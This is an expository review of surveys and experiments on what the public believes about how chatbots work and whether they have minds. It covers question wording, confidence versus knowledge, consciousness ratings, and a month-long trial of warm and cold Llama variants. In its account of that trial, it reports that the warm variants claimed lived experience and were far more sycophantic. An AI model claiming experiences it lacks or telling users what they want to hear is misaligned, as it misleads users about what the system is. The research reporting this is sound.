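The same calculation applies to word prediction. The 27 percent figure for regular users implies about 28 percent for everyone else, with a margin of about 6 points on the difference. Regular users could therefore be up to 5 points more likely than others to know how a chatbot produces its answers, and the survey might not detect it, but a large advantage is very unlikely.

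On a third question, about how AI systems learn to write, 39 percent of respondents chose the correct answer, that the AI read huge amounts of text. Another 33 percent answered that programmers wrote down rules, and 23 percent that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Mishra found that frequent users and college graduates were more likely to be right than non-users and people without degrees. Gen Z, the youngest adult generation, did best, while older people tended to choose the answer about programmers' rules. He compared people by use, education and age separately, so frequent users may have done better because they were younger or better educated.

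Users knew more about how chatbots learn but not about how they answer, as one would expect from McCloskey's findings on physics students. Someone who thinks that training stores the text can get the learning question right and still choose the database for the answering question. At least 11 percent of respondents made this combination of choices or another that was right on learning and wrong on answering, since 39 percent got the learning question right and 28 percent got the answering question right.

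### How the wording affects the answers

The four shares on the question about how chatbots answer add up to 100 percent, so none of the respondents were counted as not knowing. People who had never thought about what a chatbot does had to choose something, and a database is a familiar option. Some of the 45 percent who chose it probably had no theory before they were asked.

Some people may have avoided the correct option because "guessing" sounds like a criticism. A person who gets useful answers every day may be reluctant to say that the chatbot guesses. That would lower users' scores more than non-users' and could hide a real difference in knowledge.

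A larger problem is that ChatGPT could already search the web in August 2025, but no answer option described writing a reply from search results. For respondents who had seen ChatGPT do this, the closest option was "Looking up the exact answer in a database", so the 45 percent who chose it probably include some of them. *How do people think AI works?* describes the choice as a critical misconception that may lead to unwarranted trust, but for people who had noticed the search feature, it is mostly a clumsy description of something true.

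Other researchers have separated copying from searching. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants who had received an explanation of language models answered a question about how such models generate text. The options were repeatedly predicting the next most likely word, copying text the model had been exposed to, using search engines, and following a complex set of strict rules. Searching still counted as a wrong answer, but a model can request a search and then predict the words of its reply, so searching and predicting aren't really alternatives.

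No single wording of a survey question can be right for every product. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out that one person may use both an employer's chatbot that can read internal documents but not the internet, and an agent that can open files on their own computer. This person could honestly answer yes for one and no for the other if asked whether "AI" looks things up. A survey could avoid this problem by naming a product and asking about a reply that the product gave without running a search.

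Open questions let researchers ask people how they think chatbots work without suggesting theories to them. *A Survey of AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (Aji, Amriani and colleagues, 2026) asked schoolteachers in late 2025 to explain what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and giving an answer. After teachers in a pilot said one question felt like a test of technical knowledge, the researchers reworded it to ask for the teacher's own understanding. They analysed 130 sets of answers and excluded two others that they judged to be AI-generated.

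Most teachers (69.2 percent) said little more than that ChatGPT processes the instruction and returns a response. Another 21.5 percent said that it searches the internet or a database, and 4.6 percent said that it learns the user's habits. Only six teachers (4.6 percent) used technical terms, and their explanations were often no deeper than the others. One said that it "uses NLP techniques", which names the field, natural language processing, without explaining how ChatGPT works.

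The share who described a lookup is less than half of the 45 percent in the US survey. The two groups differ in country and profession, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the format of the question. But the gap fits the suspicion that a list of options leads people with vague impressions to pick a definite theory. The open question has the opposite weakness, because a teacher who writes one line in an online form may know more than they wrote, and a vague answer doesn't show whether they would expect a made-up reference. Aji and colleagues also counted internet search and database lookup as the same misconception, which causes the same problem as in the US survey.

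Aji and colleagues recruited teachers through professional contacts, and 61 percent of those who completed the survey worked in West Java. They suspect the sample over-represents teachers who like technology. Nearly all respondents (96.2 percent) supported teachers' use of AI, so even people who were keen on AI could say little about how it works. The researchers didn't compare heavier users with lighter ones.

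### Knowing the word and knowing the risk

The hallucination question shows only that half the public doesn't know what the word means, not that half doesn't know AI can make things up, as Mishra concludes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked 1,503 US adults in May 2025 about the mistakes themselves. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2 percent said it never does. A majority also said it at least sometimes makes up things that don't exist. Many people therefore seem to know that a chatbot may invent things but not know the usual name for this.

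That survey may overstate how well people understand chatbots. It began by defining generative AI as something that creates new content from patterns in existing data, which gave respondents a hint. Respondents could also easily agree that mistakes happen "sometimes", since that is true of nearly everything, without knowing which answers to doubt.

Kelley and colleagues found no effect of use on whether people thought AI often makes mistakes. For people who used it both at work and at home, the odds of saying so were 0.92 times those of non-users, but the 95 percent confidence interval, 0.62 to 1.37, is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. However, people who called themselves very familiar with generative AI had odds of saying it often makes mistakes that were 2.64 times those of people unfamiliar with it.

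These figures come from a statistical model that compares users and non-users with the same level of familiarity with AI. If using AI makes people familiar with it, and familiarity makes them aware of mistakes, the model would show this as an effect of familiarity, not of use. Even without this adjustment, though, users and non-users gave fairly similar answers, so the effect of use can't have been large unless something else offset it.

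In the written answers, respondents linked the risk of mistakes to where they thought chatbots' answers come from. One saw no need to check: "No I trust it because it has access to the entire internet". Another gave a similar reason, that the tools draw on data already on the web. For these two, the lookup theory led to trust, as Mishra feared. A third respondent held nearly the same theory but thought AI needs checking because it gets its information from Reddit and other places where anyone can say anything. Whether people who hold this theory check the answers seems to depend on how much they trust the internet.

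Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking results, 75 percent said they did so at least some of the time, though people may overstate how often they check. Eleven percent said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which would miss a plausible error on an unfamiliar subject.

### Awareness, confidence and a knowledge test in 2026

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). About three in ten named chatbots in general or a particular brand. Robots and science fiction came next at 8 percent, then images and videos at 7 percent, while 3 percent said search engines.

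In Pew's surveys, the share of people who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 47 percent in 2025. It was 48 percent in 2026, when Pew also changed the wording slightly. Awareness of chatbots grew faster, with the share who had heard a lot about them rising from 28 percent in August 2024 to 44 percent in February 2026. These questions don't measure whether what people heard was accurate.

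In Pew's survey, 18 percent of adults said they were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, 22 percent said somewhat confident, and 8 percent said not too or not at all confident. Most of the others didn't use chatbots. Among users, a little over a third were highly confident and about a sixth lacked confidence. Pew's report doesn't compare this confidence with a test of knowledge.

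A survey from July 2026 does make that comparison. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, researchers asked 5,154 US adults whether they understood the basics of how AI works, and had them judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. In April, YouGov had asked Americans a much simpler question, what the abbreviation "LLM" stands for. Both surveys reported separate results for people who use AI every day:

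| Survey | Measure | All adults | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2026 | Knew what "LLM" stands for | 34% | 41% |
| Rutgers, July 2026 | Average score on 12 statements | 48% | 49% |
| Rutgers, July 2026 | Said they understand the basics | 59% | 82% |

Daily users made up 27 percent of the Rutgers sample, which implies that about 50 percent of the other respondents claimed to understand the basics and that their average score was just under 48 percent. Daily users were about 30 points ahead in confidence and 1 to 2 points ahead in knowledge. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent on average if respondents had to call each statement accurate or inaccurate, but a score of 48 percent would reflect more knowledge if they could also say they weren't sure.

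This is consistent with frequent users being more prone to the illusion of explanatory depth. Alternatively, they may have taken "the basics of how AI works" to mean knowing how to get a good answer out of it, and been right that they know this. The researchers didn't ask people to explain how AI works and then rate themselves again, which is the second half of the usual test for the illusion.

Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the Rutgers report, concludes that "Use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". The comparison does not establish that use increases confidence, since people who feel confident with technology may be more willing to use AI every day. The researchers also surveyed a panel of online volunteers, and although they weighted it to match the population, such a panel may include few people who are uncomfortable with computers.

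Daily users' lead on the YouGov question is larger, at 7 points, but this too may have little to do with use. Sixty percent of Gen Z knew what "LLM" stands for, compared with 18 percent of Baby Boomers, so daily users could have a 7-point lead just because they are somewhat younger than average.

### Who the users were before they started

None of these surveys can show who became a user or what users believed beforehand. In the August 2025 survey, 27 percent of regular users chose word prediction. Before these people began using chatbots, the share could have been 20 percent and then risen with use, or it could have been 35 percent and then fallen as they saw chatbots search the web. The survey would have produced the same figure either way.

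AI users probably differed from other people before they started using it. In late 2024, Rutgers RAD Collaboratory's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* reported that people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to use AI and also knew more about it. If that was still true of daily users in 2026, they should have scored well above other people even if use had taught them nothing. They didn't, and it is hard to tell why. Their early advantage may have shrunk as AI use spread, with the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rising from 50 to 72 percent between the two surveys. Or daily use may have given some people new misconceptions.

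The surveys also define "use" differently. It can mean using chatbots at least sometimes or using AI every day, but none of these comparisons measures how many years someone has used a chatbot. A person who started last month and asks thirty questions a day counts as a heavier user than someone who has used a chatbot every week since 2022, even though the second person has had far more time to see it change.

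An average can also hide changes in individuals, as in the radio experiment. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked answers at first but became more trusting after using AI for a long time. Another always checked after receiving references that didn't exist. Like the graduate students, both were describing their own past, and people don't remember very reliably what they used to think. Someone who now knows that chatbots invent references may think they suspected it all along.

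## Surveys on whether people think chatbots have minds

Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers may or may not also think it understands them or likes being thanked, so researchers ask about minds separately. They have no agreed answers to score people against, so they report how many people attribute a mind to a chatbot and how much of a mind they attribute to it. Both figures depend heavily on how the researchers ask.

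### Thinking and feeling

Most of these surveys build on a 2007 study by the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), they showed people pictures and short descriptions of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked about their mental faculties. The answers separated these faculties into agency, which includes planning, remembering, communicating and self-control, and experience, which includes pain, joy, fear and hunger. People rated a dog high in experience and low in agency, a robot moderate in agency and low in experience, and a typical human high in both.

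People who see agency in something tend to hold it responsible for what it does, while people who see experience in it tend to think that others can harm it. Some psychologists have since argued for three dimensions instead of two, but Banks and Li (2026) keep the original two in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*. They recruited passers-by at places such as community fairs and a museum. On a scale from 1 to 7, these people gave AI in general an average of 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience.

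In Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025), 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below adults. For experience, they rated it below everything except robots. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 US adults rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence and ten related to experience. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

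Some of the agency items measure abilities that hardly require a mind. Someone who rates ChatGPT highly for memory may only mean that it stores facts about its users, which it does.

### How the format changes the headline

Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 US adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 (clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly has them). The average rating was about 26, and a third of participants chose 1. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reported the result as "Most people say yes", but that majority includes anyone who chose 2 or higher. A year later, a new sample gave a median rating of 6 on the same scale.

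The Sentience Institute has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in the US since 2021. Respondents are asked whether any existing robot or AI is sentient, and can answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" (*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, 2024). In 2023, fewer than a fifth said yes, and about 10 percent said that ChatGPT is sentient.

Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that ChatGPT is conscious might choose 5 on the sliding scale, and a journalist would count them among those who attribute consciousness to it. In AIMS the same person would probably answer "no" or "not sure". AIMS also asks about sentience rather than consciousness. Sentience usually means the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience, and a person could think that a chatbot has experiences without thinking that any of them feel good or bad.

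A Polish survey, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, used the 1–100 scale with 1,736 people. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) asked two US samples the AIMS question in late 2024. One sample was nationally representative, and the other came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research.

| Survey | Question | Result |
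|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming, 2023 | ChatGPT's consciousness, 1 to 100 | 67% above 1 |
| Colombatto and colleagues, 2024, Prolific | Same scale | 57% above 1 |
| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, Poland | Same scale | 74% above the minimum |
| *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, 2023 | Is any existing robot or AI sentient? | 18.8% yes, 42.2% no, 39.0% not sure |
| Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, representative | Same question | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
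| Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, Prolific | Same question | 11% yes, 64% no, 25% not sure |

The two Prolific samples make the best comparison because they come from the same platform a few months apart. In one, 57 percent rated ChatGPT above the bottom of the scale and 43 percent chose the bottom. In the other, 11 percent said "yes" and 64 percent said "no", although the question covered every robot and AI in existence, which should have made "yes" easier to choose. Apparently, many people who move a slider slightly off the bottom would say "no" if asked directly.

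An even bigger majority allows for AI consciousness when the question uses a five-point scale. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), 123 people rated how likely it is that AI could experience consciousness. Only 11 chose "completely unlikely", and the other 91 percent allowed for some possibility. Respondents may have taken "could" to include future systems.

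Other writers make these findings sound stronger when they repeat them. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, says surveys found that most participants claimed ChatGPT was conscious, but a rating of 2 or 3 doesn't show that a participant claimed this.

Peters does, however, explain well why even a clear "yes" is hard to interpret. A respondent may be giving the answer that seems expected, showing loyalty to an online community of chatbot fans, or keeping up a fiction they enjoy. Someone else may treat chatbots as conscious only as a precaution, because wrongly ignoring a conscious being seems worse than the opposite mistake. Peters distinguishes ten such attitudes, from deliberate pretence to delusion, and only some of them are beliefs. A "no" can be hard to interpret too. The graduate student who called a chatbot a mathematical framework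 but felt bad about being rude to it would probably have answered "no" in a survey.

### Do heavier users see more of a mind?

Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. They had expected the opposite because frequent users seemed likely to come to see it as a tool, Colombatto said in *Tool or conscious entity?* (McKenzie, 2024). Colombatto also said that the survey cannot show the direction of the link. Talking to ChatGPT might make it seem conscious, or people who already thought it conscious might talk to it more. Some trait, such as loneliness or a general tendency to anthropomorphise, might also lead people both to use it more and to see it as conscious.

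One experiment offers some support for the idea that using chatbots leads people to attribute more mental capacities to them. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, 2026; first version March 2023) found that people attributed more mental capacities to ChatGPT after reading as few as three of its answers. The effect depended on how prone a person was to anthropomorphise. Pazhoohi suggests in Psychology Today that familiarity may make chatbots seem less like tools and more like social actors. But many people in early 2023 had never seen ChatGPT write anything, and surprise at its fluency could raise ratings at first without continuing to raise them with further use.

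Colombatto and colleagues measured use again in 2024, this time asking separately about general chatbots, voice assistants and "social AI" such as the companion app Replika. Respondents reported each on an eight-point scale, from never to more than once a day. With the other two kinds of use held constant, each step up in chatbot use was associated with 0.3 more points of consciousness attributed to ChatGPT (95 percent confidence interval −1.0 to 1.6), and each step up in social AI use with 4.5 more points (3.2 to 5.8). If the relationship is linear, the heaviest chatbot users would rate ChatGPT about 2 points higher than people who never use chatbots, and the heaviest social AI users would rate it about 32 points higher than people who never use social AI.

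The original link may therefore have come partly from people who used both ChatGPT and companion apps. Using companion apps might lead people to see a mind in chatbots, since companies design the apps to seem caring. People already inclined to see a mind in chatbots might also be more likely to use the apps. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because few people would download an artificial friend if they found the idea absurd.

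An undergraduate thesis, *Factors Involved On The Attribution Of Consciousness To Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Sakakibara Olgini Capello, 2025), found a link in the other direction. In a survey of 220 undergraduates, those who used AI more often attributed less consciousness to ChatGPT. A tendency to anthropomorphise was strongly associated with attributing more. Another thesis, Jacobs's *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, found that loneliness predicted how much experience, but not how much agency, people attributed to language models, and that the link with experience depended on their earlier exposure to the models. This fits the theory that people anthropomorphise partly because they want company, since someone who wants company presumably cares more about whether a chatbot feels than whether it plans.

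The link with use was positive in 2023, close to zero in 2024 and negative among one group of students in 2025. The samples and measures differ too much to treat this as a trend, but the results are evidence against the idea that ordinary use steadily and strongly persuades people that a chatbot is conscious.

### Changes between 2021 and 2024

The share of people who thought that sentient AI already existed hardly changed across three waves of the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, although ChatGPT came out between the first two. It was 18.1 percent in 2021, 18.8 percent in 2023 and 17 percent in 2024. The margin of error for the 2024 figure is about 2.3 points, so the small differences may be noise.

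Ratings of particular capacities did change. According to the Sentience Institute's 2023 report, people saw more mind in existing AI than in 2021, including a greater capacity to think analytically. This was among nine statistically significant changes out of 93 comparisons. Chance would produce four or five at the usual 5% threshold, unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Still, it would make sense for the release of a program that can write essays to raise agency ratings but not to change beliefs about sentience.

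Most AIMS questions are about "robots/AIs" in general, and respondents rated large language models lower than AI as a whole. Some respondents may have been thinking of robots from films.

On Colombatto and Fleming's scale, attributions fell from an average of 25.6 in July 2023 to 21.5 in the summer of 2024, and the share of people who chose the minimum rose from 33 to 43 percent. About half of the 2024 participants had first done a task that involved advice from ChatGPT. The rest gave their ratings first, which makes them a fairer comparison with 2023, and they averaged 18.7. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that attributions fell because the two samples contained different kinds of people.

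How much mind people see in AI can differ between survey samples. In the 2024 AIMS wave, the Prolific sample saw less mind in AI than the representative sample, although 64 percent of the Prolific sample had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the representative sample. Pauketat and colleagues could not explain the gap by age, income, politics or experience with AI. The difference in exposure should have raised the Prolific ratings, because people who read or watched more about AI tended to see more mind in it. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran another wave in 2025 but does not give the results.

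### What AI researchers believe

If people attribute minds to chatbots only because they don't know how the systems work, AI researchers should hardly do so at all. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 US adults in May 2024. They told respondents that a system with subjective experience perceives and feels things from a point of view of its own, and asked some of them how likely it was that AI systems had it at different dates:

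| Median estimate | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The researchers were more sceptical than the public about existing systems. Their average estimate for 2024 was 12 percent, far above the median, because a minority gave much higher figures. They were less inclined than the public to think that AI will never have experiences. Knowing how the systems work evidently doesn't settle the question for them, though researchers who build AI are not necessarily experts on consciousness.

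The public put the chance that ChatGPT is conscious at 5 percent, which is another reason to doubt that most people think it is. Someone who gives a chance that low is at most unsure.

The public and the researchers differed more on which abilities would require an AI to have subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, at a human level. Most researchers did not think it was necessary for any of the abilities on the list. Someone who holds the public's view and then reads a good book by a chatbot has a reason to conclude that the chatbot feels something. Better chatbots could therefore lead more people to believe that chatbots have experiences, even if those people have learned nothing new about how chatbots work.

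### Whether attributing a mind is a mistake

Several researchers consider it a mistake to attribute consciousness to chatbots. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* calls this "over-attribution", on the grounds that chatbots have no body, no basis for emotion and no known substrate for experience, and that people confuse fluent language with consciousness. Chatbots seem more conscious when they use an emotional tone or phrases such as "I might be wrong". A model trained on human writing would produce such phrases whether or not it felt anything.

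Peters adds that most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious. On this view, users who sincerely believe chatbots are conscious have often gone beyond the evidence and deserve some blame, but users who are playing along with a fiction deserve none.

These arguments give more reason to think that people's reasons are poor than that their conclusions are wrong. *AI models as consciousness attributors* separates the question of whether a system is conscious from the question of why people say it is, and points out that the cues people respond to are not necessarily reliable signs of consciousness. A person can still reach a true belief through a bad cue. If the cues are unreliable, a survey majority is not evidence for or against chatbots having experiences.

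Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use "deflationists" for people who reject every attribution of mentality to language models and "inflationists" for people who accept at least some. They criticise the arguments deflationists use to debunk such attributions. Henry Shevlin, a co-author, discusses one of these arguments in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. The argument is that a chatbot can't believe or want anything because an account of its algorithm already explains everything it does. Shevlin calls arguments of this kind "often too quick", drawing on the vision scientist David Marr's point that one can describe the same system at several levels. An engineer who explains a calculator's circuits hasn't shown that it isn't adding. Similarly, someone can know that a chatbot predicts the next token and still think, without contradiction, that it has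 something like beliefs.

Shevlin also sets out an argument for attributing mental states to ChatGPT. People can often predict what it will say by treating it as a helpful and honest assistant with beliefs and goals, and the simplest explanation might be that it has something like them. But successful prediction is weak evidence of mental states. People who wrongly think a thermostat works like a valve can still predict its behaviour well enough to heat their homes, and readers can predict what a character in a novel will do from the character's beliefs and desires, although the character doesn't exist.

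The argument from prediction also supports attributing beliefs and desires to chatbots better than it supports attributing feelings. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) covers only beliefs, desires and intentions, which it examines through a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. Being able to predict what a chatbot will write next is little evidence that it feels pain or joy. Survey respondents make much the same distinction when they rate ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Researchers who count all attributions of mind as one mistake would therefore fault people for high ratings on reasoning, which many philosophers would defend, as well as for high ratings on fear, which few would.

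### Attributed minds and trust

The distinction also matters for how people use a chatbot's advice. Colombatto and colleagues asked their 410 participants 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their minds. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, so it was about as accurate as the participants, at 62 percent. Participants disagreed with it on 39 percent of the questions and switched to it on 58 percent of those. Switching did not change their overall accuracy, which stayed at about 63 percent.

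People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often. Among those who attributed almost no experience (the capacity for feelings) to it, people who rated its intelligence 10 points higher switched to its answer in about 3 percent more of the cases where they had disagreed with it. People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT took somewhat less of its advice, but this relationship was less certain, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional system to be biased or unpredictable.

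There was strong evidence against a positive link between the single rating of ChatGPT's consciousness and how much people took its advice. People who rated it as more conscious also tended to attribute more intelligence and more experience to it, and the opposite effects of these two on taking advice may have cancelled out. Yet people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. Researchers who only asked people about their trust would have concluded that seeing consciousness in a chatbot makes people rely on it.

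The researchers measured beliefs without trying to change them, so they can't show that thinking ChatGPT is intelligent causes people to follow its advice. But the accuracy of the advice seems to have had little influence, since participants who happened to get more accurate advice neither followed it more nor rated ChatGPT as more intelligent. They couldn't tell from the task which answers were right, so they had to rely on their existing opinion of ChatGPT. A chatbot's apparent feelings may matter more when people ask about relationships or their mental health, where a chatbot that seems to care might be more persuasive than one that only seems intelligent.

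## Studies that follow the same users over time

The 2024 survey in which users of companion apps attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT could not show whether the apps had changed their minds. One way to find out is to randomly assign people different kinds of chatbot and question them repeatedly over days or weeks. Researchers published several such studies in 2025 and 2026. Most focused on whether chatbots make people attached to them or affect their relationships with other people, and asked what participants thought a chatbot was only as a secondary question.

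### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these studies. The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, that acted anywhere from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The middle version was the unaltered model. The warm versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed lived experience and showed interest in the user's life. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for the same traits. The typical 2025 model scored a little over a quarter of the way from the middle version to the warmest, so the warm versions exaggerated a tendency that ordinary chatbots already have.

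Between April and June 2025, 1,996 UK adults began a month of conversations with one of the versions, for five to ten minutes every weekday. They were randomly assigned a version, a topic (their own wellbeing or UK policy), and a chatbot that either did or did not receive summaries of their earlier conversations. Differences between these groups at the end are therefore very likely effects of the version, the topic or the memory. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and about a month later 87 percent of them answered further questions. Comparisons between one session and twenty are less reliable, because people were not randomly assigned to a number of sessions.

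Chatbots normally adapt to the person they are talking to, which makes it hard to say what a user has been exposed to. Kirk and colleagues limited this problem by altering the model itself instead of giving it written instructions. When users in simulated conversations asked the chatbot to change its style, for instance to act more like a tool, the altered versions' style shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for chatbots that only had written instructions.

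After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. People with a warm version rated it 11 points more engaging than people with a cold version did after the first conversation, but the gap was 4 points by the twentieth. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so about half of the narrowing came from people getting used to a chatbot they had at first found less engaging. Participants found warm and cold versions equally helpful, and their helpfulness ratings stayed about the same all month.

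Attachment showed the opposite pattern. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". People with warm versions scored 6 points higher on sadness. Across all versions, sadness rose by about 2 points a week, though mostly in the last week. The last Friday's answers are hard to compare with the earlier ones because participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, whereas on earlier Fridays they would get it back on Monday.

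Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time, and their pay was fixed. Forty-four percent said goodbye, compared with 28 percent of those who had only one session. But many users of the coldest version also said goodbye, possibly out of curiosity about how it would respond, and 16 percent of them felt more negative towards it afterwards.

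On Fridays, participants also rated whether they felt connected to the chatbot, whether it was "aware of what I am thinking or feeling", and whether it really understood them. Users of warm versions scored 10 points higher on these three statements combined. Scores fell in all groups by 1.7 points a week, or about 5 points between the first Friday and the last. They fell somewhat faster for the warmer versions.

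Two of those three statements are about the chatbot rather than the user's feelings. They are the study's closest thing to a weekly measure of what users believed about the chatbot's mind, and agreement with them fell with use. Colombatto and Fleming had predicted something similar, that frequent users would come to see ChatGPT as a tool. The drop is weak evidence of a change in belief, though, because a person who agrees that a chatbot "really understands me" may only mean that the conversation went well. Someone who has heard the same sympathetic phrases twenty times could also give a lower rating out of boredom, without changing their mind about what the chatbot is.

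Participants also placed the chatbot on a scale from tool to friend. On average they put it nearer to tool, but people with warm versions put it 14 points closer to friend than people with cold ones. This was one of the largest effects of warmth in the study. The ratings showed no significant trend over the four weeks. Participants first rated the chatbot after five conversations, so any change had probably happened by then.

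### How beliefs about consciousness shifted

At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues asked two kinds of question about consciousness in AI assistants in general. The first was how conscious they seem "when you interact with them". People who had used a warm version rated this 11.0 points higher, out of 100, than people who had used a cold one. The second kind combined five questions about what AI assistants really are: whether they are actually conscious, can feel emotions, are aware of their own existence, are upset by insults, and are pleased by thanks. The warm groups scored 4.9 points higher on these. Most participants still did not think that AI is truly conscious.

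A person can give a higher answer to the first question without changing their idea of what chatbots are. After a month with a program that talks about its feelings, someone can correctly report that such programs seem conscious without believing that they are. The second result is harder to explain this way, because these participants had talked to one chatbot in the study but answered differently about whether AI assistants in general have feelings.

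The second effect was a 4.9-point difference between the average for the two warm versions and the average for the two cold ones. On the researchers' scale, which runs from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest, these two groups are on average 1.5 units apart. The effect was close to linear, so each unit is worth about 3.3 points, which is also the difference between the unaltered Llama, at 0, and the warmest version. The typical 2025 model was at 0.28 on this scale, which would put its users less than 1 point above users of the unaltered Llama. Each extra year of a participant's age went with 0.13 points less belief in AI consciousness, so the gap between warm and cold versions was about as large as the gap between people 38 years apart in age.

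Kirk and colleagues write that exposure to a relationship-seeking chatbot increased these beliefs. It did compared with exposure to a cold chatbot, but they asked about consciousness only at the end, so we don't know what participants believed at the start. The straight line suggests that the coldest version lowered belief, relative to the unaltered model, about as much as the warmest version raised it. Over the month, belief could have risen in every group, or fallen in every group and fallen least in the warm ones.

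The study shows that a chatbot's manner can affect what people believe about AI consciousness, which surveys could not settle. It does not show whether a month of using a chatbot makes people more or less inclined to believe it is conscious, because the researchers did not also ask participants about this at the start.

People who had only one session showed no such effect. About a month later, those who had talked to a warm version and those who had talked to a cold one differed by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated interactions before they extend an impression of one chatbot to AI systems in general. That may be right, but the daily users answered straight after their final conversation, while the single-session users answered after a month without one. A single session might have had an effect that wore off, and the effect of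 twenty sessions might wear off too.

The study also doesn't show which features of a warm chatbot affect people. The warm versions claimed experiences, made jokes, expressed concern and agreed with users more. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the model's score rose from 37 percent at a setting slightly colder than those in the trial to 89 percent at one slightly warmer. Users may have been affected by the chatbot's claims to have feelings, which they could believe or disbelieve, or simply by its good company, which would be a stranger and more interesting result.

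The other two randomly assigned factors, conversation topic and chatbot memory, also had effects. Participants who talked about their wellbeing rated AI assistants 5.4 points higher on seeming conscious than those who talked about policy, and participants whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations rated them 4.5 points higher than those whose chatbot did not. The memory result provides some of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues lacked when they argued that memory would make chatbots seem more real. Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, so it seems to have changed what people thought the chatbot was without making them enjoy it more.

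People who had used AI heavily before the study placed their assigned chatbot 7 points closer to friend than people who had rarely or never used it, and were 11 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. Those who already liked the idea of a sociable AI reacted more strongly still, often by more than 15 points. Both groups responded more to all the chatbots, and neither was detectably more sensitive to the companion-like ones in particular. At least part of the difference was there when the study began, but a survey taken afterwards would have made it look as if heavy use had made these people fond of chatbots.

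### People who want company

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared chatbot users with people who had no chatbot. They asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. They describe three earlier studies, which lasted three to five weeks. Only one had a control group, whose members kept using AI and the internet as usual. One of the other two, by Croes and Antheunis (2021), predates ChatGPT.

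On days 7, 14 and 21, participants answered 22 questions about whether the thing they were using had experiences, agency, consciousness and human likeness. One item was "The Replika chatbot has consciousness of itself". On the first day, before anyone knew which task they would get, they rated how much they wanted company, support and someone to talk to at that moment.

People who wanted company more tended to anthropomorphise Replika more. Guingrich and Graziano measured this desire before the chatting began, so the chatbot can't have caused it. A one-time survey couldn't rule that out. The result fits Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's proposal that people see human traits in things partly because they want company. It doesn't prove the proposal, because the desire for company wasn't randomly assigned, and another trait, such as a habit of giving high ratings, could raise both scores.

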